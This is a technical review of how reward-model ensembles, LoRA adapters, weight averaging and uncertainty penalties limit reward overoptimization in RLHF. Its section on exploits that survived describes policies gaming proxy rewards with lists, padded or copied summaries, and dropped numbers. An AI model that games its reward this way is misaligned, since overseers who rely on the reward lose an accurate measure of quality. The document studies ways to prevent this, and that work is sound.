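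In an invented example, a prompt has three answers, A, B and C, which the reference policy gives equally often and the reward model scores at 3, 2 and 0. Partway through training, a policy has moved most of C's share to B and gives A 33% of the time, B 60% and C 7%. It has drifted about 0.25 nats from the reference policy and averages a reward of 2.2. A policy trained to convergence at β = 1.4 also drifts 0.25 nats, but it gives A 62% of the time and averages 2.5. Including the first policy in a frontier would make this reward model look worse than it is.

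This matters most when a policy learns faster from some reward models than from others, as Coste and colleagues found with large and small ones. A curve traced during training then reflects both how fast the policy learns and how good the reward is.

The argument applies to proxy reward, but a frontier shows gold reward. In the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, runs with a KL penalty reached higher proxy reward at the same drift, but their gold reward was not measurably higher. Longer training at a fixed drift could lower gold reward if the policy spends that time learning to exploit the proxy. Training to convergence is still the better test of an ensemble, because it gives the policy time to find the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues say only that their runs were roughly converged, and a fixed number of steps may suit some reward models better than others.

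### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining-seed ensembles had the best reward-KL frontier on both TL;DR and dialogue when scored by T5-XXL. The next table shows the TL;DR scores for the median rule, which Eisenstein and colleagues plotted. The scores have no natural zero, so for comparison, policies trained at β = 0.5, the strongest KL penalty, scored between −0.7 and −1.0.

| Reward-model size | Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.01 |
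|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | Single model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220 million | Fine-tuning seeds | −0.38 | −0.51 | −1.94 |
| 220 million | Pretraining seeds | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.87 |
| 770 million | Single model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million | Fine-tuning seeds | 0.81 | 1.60 | 1.48 |
| 770 million | Pretraining seeds | 0.85 | 1.90 | 2.01 |
| 3 billion | Single model | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
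| 3 billion | Fine-tuning seeds | 0.96 | 1.94 | 2.21 |
| 3 billion | Pretraining seeds | 1.09 | 2.03 | 2.43 |

At 770 million parameters, lowering β from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced gold reward for the single models and the fine-tuning-seed ensemble but increased it for the pretraining-seed ensemble. At 220 million parameters, the smallest size, every method overoptimized. This was the only size at which pretraining-seed ensembles did so, as measured by T5-XXL. The fine-tuning-seed ensemble finished with lower gold reward than the single models at this size, and both finished far below a policy that had barely trained.

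In the same figures, none of the KL coefficients tried brought a single reward model up to the level of the pretraining-seed ensemble. With 770-million-parameter models on TL;DR, the scores at each method's best β were 1.51 for single models, 1.60 for fine-tuning-seed ensembles and 2.01 for pretraining-seed ensembles. In dialogue they were 1.83, 2.09 and 2.38. The pretraining-seed ensemble therefore provided a benefit that early stopping or a larger KL penalty could not. The grid of coefficients was coarse, but a value in between would be unlikely to close gaps this wide.

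The advantage of pretraining seeds was less consistent under the mean rule. With the largest models on TL;DR at β = 0.01, the pretraining-seed policy scored 2.37 and the fine-tuning-seed policy 2.36. The published results give β but not each policy's KL, so it is unclear whether the pretraining-seed policy reached its score with a lower KL.

Penalizing disagreement brought no reliable benefit. In the same setting, subtracting one standard deviation from the mean raised the pretraining-seed ensemble's score slightly, to 2.40, but lowered the fine-tuning-seed ensemble's to 2.17. With the smallest dialogue models at β = 0.025, the same penalty cut the pretraining-seed ensemble's score from 1.22 to 0.64. Drift may have differed in these runs too. Even so, most of the gain in this experiment seems to have come from combining varied reward models rather than from penalizing their disagreement.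 That differs from Coste's PPO results, where the pessimistic rules beat the mean. The minimum might have done better in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not report reinforcement learning results for it.

PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single models after reinforcement learning, and the pretraining-seed ensembles reached equal or better win rates at lower drift. But PaLM 2's ratings showed more overoptimization than T5-XXL's, with win rates falling as drift grew. T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, so it probably overrated the policies that had drifted furthest. The table's scores at β = 0.01 may therefore be too high, including those for pretraining-seed ensembles.

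On the factual summaries, ensembles did only slightly better than single models, and the choice of seeds made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy could score well on every reward model for this task in the same simple way.

### Five exploits that survived

The researchers examined the policies' outputs by hand, looking for habits that were far more common after training than in either the reference policy's answers or the preference data. They identified five that ensembles did not prevent. They tracked each one in policies trained on the mean score of a pretraining-seed ensemble of 770-million-parameter models and, for comparison, in policies trained on each member alone.

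The first exploit appeared in the dialogue task, where the policy learned to use lists, and about half of its replies contained one by the end of training. In the preference data, lists appeared in about 8% of the answers people preferred and about 8% of those they rejected, so raters showed no overall preference for them. The reward models may have learned to favor something that often accompanies lists, such as covering several points, but the experiment doesn't show what it was.

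On TL;DR, the policy wrote summaries twice as long and copied more from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both preferences far beyond anything in the data. In the first version of their paper, Eisenstein and colleagues report that the longest stretch of text shared by summary and post grew from 28.2 to 49.1 characters, or about 70%, though the final version describes the increase as a doubling. Some of this increase could be a side effect of the extra length, since a longer summary has more room for a long copied passage.

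The policy trained for factual accuracy instead quickly began writing shorter summaries, the fourth exploit, and stopped including numbers, the fifth. Leaving out numbers removed the risk of getting them wrong. For example, a report that a court charged four brothers over offenses between 2008 and 2014 could become a sentence saying that some men had appeared in court. The reward model scored only whether the article supported the summary, so it did not penalize missing details.

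| Task | β | Exploit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 0.05 | Lists | About 50% of replies, against 8% in the preference data |
| TL;DR | 0.01 | Longer summaries | Twice the length |
| TL;DR | 0.01 | Copying | Longest shared passage up from 28.2 to 49.1 characters |
| Factual summaries | 0.03 | Shorter summaries | Rapid fall in length |
| Factual summaries | 0.03 | Missing numbers | Rapid fall in the share of summaries with any number |

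On TL;DR, the gold reward did not reveal the exploit. With the mean rule and 770-million-parameter models, T5-XXL gave its highest score, 2.04, to the policy trained at β = 0.01, the setting in which summaries doubled in length. Judged by the frontier alone, the policy would have appeared to be still improving.

Some of the extra length may have been an improvement, since people preferred slightly longer summaries. Without human ratings of the final outputs, the experiment can't distinguish useful detail from padding. The evidence that these habits are exploits is that they went far beyond the preference data and that PaLM 2's win rates fell. The researchers selected these five habits because ensembles had failed to stop them, so the list doesn't show what share of exploits an ensemble would catch.

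Lists are the one exploit against which an uncertainty penalty might have helped. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that every member rewarded all five exploits, yet they report that policies trained on only three of the five members reached the 50% level. If the other two members rewarded lists less, there was some disagreement to penalize, which the mean rule ignores. They did not repeat the analysis with the minimum or with a standard-deviation penalty.

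### Why the members agreed

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the surviving exploits to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Models trained on the same examples disagree mostly near the boundary between the two labels. A policy that moves well away from those examples can reach answers far from any boundary, where all the models extend the same pattern and are wrong with high confidence. The first version of the paper adds that biases in a limited training set can produce such shared patterns.

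In an invented example, five reward models have all learned from TL;DR that longer summaries are better, and they add 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points for every extra 100 characters. People's slight preference for length would support such a pattern over the range of lengths in the data. For a summary 300 characters longer than usual, the models add between 2.7 and 3.3 points. The variance of these bonuses is only 0.045, so UWO at λ = 0.5 would subtract about 0.02 points from the mean bonus of 3. Even taking the minimum would leave 2.7. The models disagree more as the summary grows, but the reward for length grows much faster than the penalty.

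Eisenstein and colleagues support the general claim about ensembles by citing *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which proposed using ensembles of neural networks to estimate uncertainty. A later paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), demonstrates it more directly. Its experiments used classifiers trained to separate two groups of points on a plane, shaped like ovals in one test and crescent moons in another. The ensembles were uncertain near the line between the groups and confident far away from it, even in regions with no training points. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty depends on the distance to the nearest data, became more uncertain farther from the points.

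The two-dimensional classification result supports the explanation but does not prove it, because scoring text is a very different task. Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure how far the exploiting answers were from the preference data, or how much the ensemble's scores for them varied. They expect the same weakness in other uncertainty estimates that don't account for distance from the data, and recommend methods that do.

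A KL penalty depends on distance from the reference policy, but the reward models may not be reliable near that policy. In the dialogue task, the answers in the preference data came from a language model with 52 billion parameters, while the policy was a much smaller model from a different company. Keeping the policy close to its starting point does not keep its answers close to those the reward models were trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore regard the KL penalty as a complement to better reward models.

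### More varied ensembles

The five pretrained models at each size had the same architecture and were trained on the same kind of text, so a developer could seek more variety by using different families of models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the choice of family matters. In that study, ten leading open reward models scored every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", relatively higher, while those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively higher.

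Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest early in training and then narrowed, but it did not close with 77,000 comparisons. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. The dialogue reward models in the Google experiment had learned from only about 22,000 comparisons, so it is unsurprising that pretraining still influenced them.

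Reward models from different families can still share weaknesses, though their different biases should make an ensemble more varied. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which four language models from different families judged solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was their average log-probability of answering "Yes" to a question about the solution. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it declined while the average reward kept rising.

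That experiment differs from the others in three ways that may have made the failure more likely: the judges had no training on human preferences, one of them was the model being trained, and their scores were averaged, which does not penalize disagreement. It still shows that four separately developed models can all give high marks to solutions that are getting worse. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which analyzes correlated errors mathematically, similarly notes that adding judges with the same errors adds little information.

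## Cheaper ensembles: low-rank adapters and averaged weights

Developers have to train every extra reward model, keep it in memory and run it on every answer the policy writes. PPO already needs memory for the policy, the reference policy and usually a value model, which predicts how much reward an answer will earn. At two bytes per parameter, five reward models with 7 billion parameters each would add 70 gigabytes, almost all the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU. These requirements have limited research too. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) could not run PPO against three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged the scores of only two models at a time for the same reason.

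Ensembles need fewer resources when their members share most of the network. Developers can put several scoring heads on one language model, or give each member its own small set of extra weights, called an adapter. They can also train several full reward models and average their weights into a single model. The table shows roughly what each design needs for five members based on a 7-billion-parameter model.

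| Design | Parameters in memory | Passes through the network per answer | Scores per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five full models | 35 billion | 5 | 5 |
| Five adapters | 7 billion, plus about 90 million | 5 | 5 |
| Five heads | 7 billion, plus about 20,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Averaged weights | 7 billion | 1 | 1 |

Low-rank adapters save a lot of memory but little scoring time. Each one changes the network's internal calculations, so an answer has to pass through the network once per member. With averaged weights, scoring takes only as much compute as with a single model, but developers still have to fine-tune every member first.

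### Several heads on one network

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three heads and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward, a method called worst-case optimization (WCO). They compared it with using a single reward model and with taking the lowest score from three separate reward models. The policy also had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold reward model had 6.7 billion. They ran PPO for 15 passes over the data so that any overoptimization had time to appear.

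With a single reward model, gold reward rose and then fell as drift increased. The three-headed model largely avoided the fall and reached about the same gold reward as the three separate models. This is one of the few comparisons between a low-compute ensemble and a full one that plots PPO results against KL. The three-headed model also took about a ninth of the training work, because it needed only one pass over the preference data, while each of the three separate models trained for three.

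Ahmed's team used three members because they thought earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth. But Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gain from the fourth, so a larger full ensemble might have outperformed the heads. The separate models also shared their pretraining, so the heads matched only the weaker of the two kinds of full ensemble that Eisenstein and colleagues had tested.

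If the heads share a fixed network, fitting each one is a logistic regression on the same data, so they tend toward the same predictions. They can still differ because gradient descent changes a head's weights only along directions in which the two answers of some training pair differed. Along all other directions, each head keeps its random starting values. The heads will therefore disagree about an answer whose internal representation is unusual in one of those untrained directions, and an uncertainty penalty relies on this disagreement. But if the shared network represents a padded answer in the same way as a thorough one, each head will give both answers the same score.

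In practice, the network below the heads trains along with them, so this is only an approximation. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge the weak link between disagreement and error that Gleave and Irving found on summaries, and suggest that open-ended instructions may behave differently. Their own analysis tested how well predicted probabilities matched actual results, not whether the heads disagree most where they are wrong. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each ensemble member, so heads that share one network would probably be even more alike.

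*Bayesian Reward Model Ensembles*, another multi-headed design and a baseline in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), first trains an ordinary reward model and then fits several heads with a squared-error loss. During PPO, it balances the ordinary reward against the lowest score from any head.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets each member change the whole network slightly. It leaves each large weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

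$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, so every member begins as an exact copy of the shared network and differs from the others only as it trains.

Zhang's team found that adapters alone were not enough to turn a language model into a good reward model. So they first trained the whole network with three heads on one set of preferences, and then trained a separate adapter and head for each ensemble member on a second set. For comparison, they built one ensemble from three heads without adapters and another from three separate models.

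They tested these with best-of-n sampling at n = 50, 100 and 200, using GPT-4 to compare the chosen answers with those of a GPT-3 baseline. At each n, drift was nearly equal across the methods, at about 2.9, 3.6 and 4.3 nats respectively. Every ensemble beat a single reward model, and the adapters and the separate models did best. This suggests that adapters can preserve most of the benefit of a full ensemble, at least for three members that start from the same language model.

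The PPO results are harder to interpret. Adapters did best there, but Zhang and colleagues plotted win rates by training step and had no full ensemble for comparison. On MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions, the PPO policy scored 4.35 when trained with adapters and 4.20 when trained with heads alone, with reported uncertainties of 0.12 and 0.10. The same table includes a score for three separate models, although Zhang and colleagues write that they could not run these models in PPO.

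These ensembles used the mean score. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean made no significant difference, so the experiment is better evidence for combining several lightweight reward models than for penalizing their disagreement.

### Penalizing disagreement between adapters

The penalty had a much clearer effect in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Its method, UP-RLHF, uses five low-rank adapters on one network and penalizes the policy both for drifting from the reference model and for disagreement among the adapters.

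They argue that a KL penalty is weak where the policy starts to go wrong. If the policy samples a bad answer that it is just as likely to give as the reference policy is, the log-ratio is zero and the KL penalty subtracts nothing. If the policy is less likely than the reference policy to give that answer, the penalty becomes a small bonus. A reward model that overrates the answer can then push its probability up, and the KL penalty grows only after this has happened. An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward the first time the policy samples the answer, provided that the reward models disagree about it.

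Zhai and colleagues would ideally penalize distance from the data distribution, which nobody can calculate, so they use disagreement as a substitute. This assumes that reward models disagree more about answers unlike their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues doubt that ordinary ensembles do so reliably, and Zhai's team likewise found that plain adapters were too similar. They added a term to the training objective to keep the adapters apart:

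$$\frac{\lVert A \rVert_*}{\lVert A \rVert_F}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} A_1 \\ \vdots \\ A_5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here A is the five members' A matrices stacked on top of one another. The numerator is the nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. Training pushes this ratio up while still fitting the preferences. If each member's A matrix were a single row of length 1, five identical rows would give a ratio of 1, and five rows at right angles would give √5, or about 2.2. Because of the denominator, scaling up all the weights doesn't raise the ratio.

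This makes the members' weights differ, but not necessarily their scores. A network can represent the same property of a text in several ways, so two adapters could use different internal signals and still both give longer texts higher scores.

Another problem is that the training loss compares the ensemble's mean score for the preferred answer with its mean score for the rejected one, and does not require each member to fit the preferences separately. If one member's score for an answer rose by a point and another member's score for the same answer fell by a point, the loss would not change. How much the members disagree therefore depends partly on their random starting values and the diversity term, as well as on the data.

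During PPO, the reward is the mean score minus a charge for the standard deviation u:

$$R_{\text{mean}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\big(u(x,y) - \bar u\big)$$

The average uncertainty ū of all the answers seen so far shifts every reward by the same amount at any given moment, so it does not affect which answers the policy prefers. UP-RLHF adds the KL penalty directly to the policy's objective rather than to this reward, as β times the average *squared* log-ratio. For answers sampled from the current policy, the expected gradient of that term is exactly twice the gradient of the KL divergence, so the term acts on average like the usual penalty with β doubled.

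Zhai's team tested the method on TL;DR summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues with a helpful assistant. For summaries, the policy had 1.3 billion parameters and the reward models had 350 million. A 6-billion-parameter gold reward model relabeled the training preferences and scored the results. For dialogue, the policy and reward models were based on Llama 2 7B. The gold reward model had only 3 billion parameters but was trained on more data. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons.

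| Task | One fully fine-tuned model | Five adapters | Five adapters with the diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 69.4% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Dialogue | 68.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The diversity term hardly affected accuracy, but it changed how uncertainty grew during PPO. With plain adapters, uncertainty rose steeply up to a KL of about 50 on the paper's scale. After that, it no longer separated good summaries from those of overoptimized policies, which had a KL of roughly 50 to 100. With the diversity term, uncertainty kept rising gradually, so it remained informative for longer.

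The most useful test of the penalty was an ablation on summarization, repeated with four random seeds. Policies trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score still overoptimized significantly. Adding the uncertainty penalty kept disagreement within a limited range and eliminated the overoptimization. Both versions averaged five adapters, so averaging can't explain the difference. However, the ablation did not compare the two versions at equal drift, so the penalty may have helped partly by slowing the policy's drift.

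The penalized policies had higher gold reward but lower proxy reward. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the penalty limits exploration by discouraging all unfamiliar answers, including good ones. The lower proxy reward is weak evidence for this, because a policy trained on the mean minus a penalty should have a lower mean score than one trained on the mean alone. But the concern is reasonable, since the policy has no way to learn that an uncertain answer is excellent. The paper also lists as limitations that the method penalizes good answers close to the training data too heavily and that the diversity term takes extra time to calculate.

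In a separate comparison, UP-RLHF reached higher gold reward than ordinary RLHF on summaries, at lower KL, and also reached higher gold reward in dialogue. Ordinary RLHF used one fully fine-tuned reward model, so these gains combine the effects of having five members and of penalizing disagreement. The experiments did not include an ensemble of five full models, so they don't show how much diversity was lost by sharing the network. Training the adapters meant updating only 4.53% as many parameters as the smaller base model contains, and 1.25% as many as the larger one.

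### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model and then averaged their weights, number by number. They call the result a weight-averaged reward model, or WARM. To see why it can replace the average of the models' scores, let φᵢ be the weights of model i and φ̄ their average. If the models are close together, the score of each is approximately:

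$$r_{\phi_i} \approx r_{\bar\phi} + \nabla r_{\bar\phi} \cdot (\phi_i - \bar\phi)$$

The differences φᵢ − φ̄ add up to zero, so averaging both sides over all the models removes the last term. The mean of the scores is therefore approximately the score of the averaged model. The error depends on the squares of the differences, so it is small when fine-tuning has not moved the models far apart.

The approximation would be exact if the gradient of the score did not change during fine-tuning. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) identifies unchanging gradients as one sufficient condition for *linear mode connectivity*, the property that interpolating between the weights of two trained models produces models that also perform well. Ramé's team confirmed this property for their reward models. The weight-averaged models were at least as accurate as the individual models were on average.

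Networks trained from scratch usually lack this property. Two of them can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, so averaging would mix unrelated units. WARM therefore can't combine models with different pretraining seeds, which were the more useful kind of variety in Eisenstein's experiments. Ramé and colleagues instead varied the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and started some reward models from earlier checkpoints of supervised fine-tuning. They also tried averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run, which would have saved most of the training compute, but this worked less well because the early checkpoints were less accurate and the late ones were too similar.

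The models being merged also need to be good at the task. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) merged a fine-tuned image reward model with its own untuned base to try to preserve the base model's visual reasoning. No mixture predicted preferences better than the fine-tuned model alone, and merging did not improve visual understanding either.

### Less memorized noise

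Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the preference labels in the training data and compared averaging the weights of pairs of reward models with averaging their scores. The weight average agreed with the flipped labels much less often, so it had memorized fewer of them. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labeled training pairs but more accurate, by at most about two percentage points, on summaries from new policies.

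A simplified two-layer model illustrates the difference between averaging reward models' scores and averaging their weights. The first layer detects features of a text, and the second gives each detected feature a weight in the score. Suppose one of five reward models has learned a meaningless feature that helps it memorize a flipped label. When we average the five scores, the feature keeps 1/5 of its influence. When we average the models' weights, both the feature's detection and its weight in the score fall to 1/5, so it keeps only 1/25 of its influence. In general, a feature learned by a fraction p of the models keeps a fraction p of its influence under score averaging and p² under weight averaging.

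By the same calculation, averaging weights instead of scores can strengthen a common bias relative to a rarer but useful signal. If every model in a large group has learned a bias, such as a preference for long answers, that bias keeps its full influence under either method. A subtle sign of quality that only half the models have learned keeps half its influence when scores are averaged and a quarter when weights are averaged. The calculation assumes independent features and a two-layer network, so real reward models may not follow it closely.

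### Drift and win rates

For best-of-n, Ramé and colleagues tested one policy with n up to 8 and another with n up to 1,000, which correspond to a KL of about 1.2 and 5.9 nats. A larger, separately pretrained reward model provided the gold reward. At equal n, WARM with two models achieved higher gold reward than averaging the same two models' scores, and WARM with six models did better still. WARM's lead over the single models was larger with noisy labels.

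Reinforcement learning gave a similar ranking. With clean labels, WARM raised the curve of gold reward against KL, and averaging more models generally raised it further. Using ten models instead of six delayed the decline in gold reward but did not raise its peak. The researchers added models in order of accuracy, so the last four were the least accurate. The best KL coefficient was lower for WARM than for a single reward model, because gold reward peaked at a higher KL. As in Coste's experiments, a better reward model reduced the need for a KL penalty.

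The policy trained on the average of two models' scores overoptimized early and ended up well below the one trained on the average of the same models' weights. The gap is surprisingly large given how similar the two methods' accuracy was. Small differences in accuracy may matter more once training steers a policy toward a reward model's mistakes, but a single pair of reward models is weak evidence that weight averaging is better in general. The experiment also didn't include a score ensemble of five or six models, so WARM's best results can't be compared with a full ensemble of the same size.

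| Method | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with WARM | A random summary from the same policy | Up to 92.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with WARM (six models), 3,500 steps | The reference policy | 99.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with WARM (six models), 3,500 steps | Reinforcement learning with the best single reward model, 3,000 steps | 79.4% |

The 79.4% win rate is the most informative of these figures because it compares two trained policies, though at different points in training and without matching their drift. PaLM-L, the Google language model that had labeled the preferences for the reward models, also served as the judge. A high win rate therefore shows that WARM captured PaLM-L's preferences well, and these may differ from human preferences.

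### One score and no disagreement

Google DeepMind trained Gemma 3, a family of open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, partly with weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Other rewards came from running code and checking answers to mathematics problems. The report does not separate the effect of weight averaging from that of the other changes, so it shows that the method is practical at this scale but not how much it helped.

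A weight-averaged model gives only one score per answer, so there is no variance for UWO to penalize and no lowest score for WCO to use. Developers could keep the original models to measure their disagreement, but this would bring back the extra computation that averaging removed. Ramé and colleagues recognize this limitation and point out that simple averages of scores often do about as well as rules that include uncertainty. That was true in Eisenstein's experiments, but in Zhai's ablation, optimizing the mean score led to overoptimization and optimizing the penalized score did not.

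The WARM paper warns that if every reward model relies mainly on length, the averaged model will probably do so too. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found a similar problem with other biases. When the preference data favored biased answers, PPO against a weight-averaged reward model made the policy more biased.

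## Uncertainty estimated from a single reward model

Averaging the weights of several reward models leaves a developer with one score per answer and no disagreement to penalize. Developers can still judge how reliable a single reward model's score is by checking how closely the answer resembles the training data, or by training the model to output a range of rewards instead of one number.

### Missing data and real disagreement

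A reward model's uncertainty is called epistemic when it comes from training on too few similar answers, and aleatoric when it comes from labelers disagreeing or making random mistakes. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the epistemic kind. For example, if raters split evenly between two answers, the estimated difference in reward after 100 comparisons is zero with a standard error of 0.2 points. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.02, but the raters still split evenly.

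A penalty meant to limit overoptimization should increase with epistemic uncertainty, because a policy can exploit a score that is wrong for lack of data. Disagreement among raters already affects the score, so penalizing it as well would count it twice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that 95% of raters prefer scores 2.9 higher than the alternative, while one that 60% prefer scores only 0.4 higher.

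Developers might still want that penalty if they prefer an answer that everyone finds acceptable to one with the same average reward that half of users love and half hate. They would face this choice about whose preferences should count even with unlimited data.

### AdvPO and the worst plausible reward

Adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO) estimates epistemic uncertainty from one reward model (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, 2024). It uses the reward model's last layer, which turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the feature vector e. The scoring head then computes the reward as φ·e, where φ is a list of weights. The researchers assume that pretraining has already produced good features, and that most of the uncertainty is about φ, which depends on the preference data.

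The next step is to record which features the training data covered. They add up the following matrix over every preferred and rejected answer:

$$M = cI + \sum_i e_i e_i^{\top}$$

The small constant c only ensures that M has an inverse. The uncertainty of a new answer is then:

$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e}$$

In an invented example, 10,000 training answers score about 1 on a thoroughness feature, and 100 others score about 1 on a flattery feature. M then has diagonal entries of roughly 10,000 and 100. A new answer that scores 1 on thoroughness has an uncertainty of 0.01b. One that scores 1 on flattery has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one that scores 3 on flattery has 0.3b. Uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the data, which ordinary ensembles do not guarantee.

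The same matrix defines a confidence region for the weights, centered on the fitted weights φ̂:

$$(\phi - \hat\phi)^{\top} M\, (\phi - \hat\phi) \le b^2$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that the true reward probably differs from the estimate by no more than U plus a constant, assuming an infinitely wide network. AdvPO then judges the policy by the weights in this region that make it look worst compared with a set of reference answers. In their experiments, these are the answers that the dataset marks as preferred. If g is the policy's average feature vector minus that of the reference answers, the worst case is:

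$$\hat\phi \cdot g - b\,\sqrt{g^{\top} M^{-1} g}$$

PPO maximizes this quantity, minus a KL penalty if one is used. The formula has the same form as the pessimistic maximum likelihood of Zhu and colleagues, but their matrix uses the difference between the two answers in each comparison, while M adds up the answers separately. If the two answers in every pair were equally long, the comparisons would contain no information about the value of length, but the uncertainty computed from M would still be low for every length in the data.

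AdvPO penalizes the uncertainty of the average answer, whereas UWO penalizes the uncertainty of each answer separately. If half of a policy's answers have a flattery value of 3, the other half have −3, and the reference answers average zero, a penalty on each answer would subtract 0.3b for every answer. AdvPO would subtract nothing, because any error in the weight for flattery would overrate one half of the answers and underrate the other half by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is generally less pessimistic than a penalty on each answer.

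### AdvPO's results

One test used a policy and a proxy reward model with 7 billion parameters each, a gold reward model with 13 billion, and no KL penalty. PPO overoptimized on both dialogue and TL;DR summaries, while AdvPO drifted only a little and kept a high gold reward. A KL penalty would also have reduced PPO's drift, so this test does not show whether AdvPO's uncertainty penalty is better than a KL penalty.

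Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely different uncertainty estimates followed the gap between proxy and gold reward during PPO. The table gives the correlations.

| Uncertainty estimate | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Features of one 7-billion-parameter model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

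Correlations this close to 1 probably reflect averages over many answers. Any quantity that rises steadily during training, including drift, would also correlate strongly with a widening gap. So these results don't show that the estimate can identify which individual answers the proxy overrates. That task is harder, and ensembles did poorly at it in Gleave and Irving's test.

The small ensemble's disagreement did not follow the gap on summaries, even with five members. Zhang and colleagues suggest that 3-billion-parameter models don't capture the preferences well enough. But the feature-based estimate still rose with the gap in a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, so model size may not fully explain the ensemble's result.

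The most relevant comparison with a KL penalty used β = 0.05 and reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders, and three people judged the pairs on which it gave inconsistent verdicts or a tie. The table shows the percentages of prompts on which AdvPO won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue, won–lost | Summaries, won–lost |
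|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| The same uncertainty estimate, charged per answer | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| UWO with three 3-billion-parameter models | 43.0–30.5 | 77–20 |
| UWO with three 7-billion-parameter models | 29.3–21.9 | 60–33 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

AdvPO beat every alternative, including an ensemble of three reward models as large as its own. But much of its lead on summaries seems to come from the reference answers. Its margin over PPO fell from 57 points to 16 (55 to 39) when PPO also used them, and with only 100 prompts, a gap that small could plausibly be chance. Reference answers did not help the ensemble of small models, which still lost to AdvPO by 76 to 19.

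The choice of checkpoints may also have favored AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts. This test had no gold reward, so that rule could select a policy that had already overoptimized. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising, so some of the gain could come from using uncertainty to decide when to stop. They did not compare the methods at equal drift or try other values of β, so the results do not establish that AdvPO has a better reward-KL frontier.

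### A reward model that outputs a distribution

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM, 2025) adds a second output to the reward model. Each answer gets a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a normal distribution. The probability that people prefer one answer to another is then the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both distributions:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(z)\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_1 - \mu_2,\; \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2\big)$$

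Here σ(z) is the logistic function, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. Training on ordinary comparisons raises the standard deviations when the means rank a pair wrongly and lowers them when the ranking is right. For example, if the preferred answer's mean is two points below the other's, the model gives the raters' choice a probability of 12% when z has no spread and about 27% when z has a standard deviation of 2.76.

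A single comparison isn't enough to separate the mean from the spread. A one-point lead with no spread and a two-point lead with a standard deviation of 2.76 both predict a preference of about 73%. The model can only learn the standard deviation σ from patterns across many answers, and it can't directly distinguish a lack of data from noisy labels.

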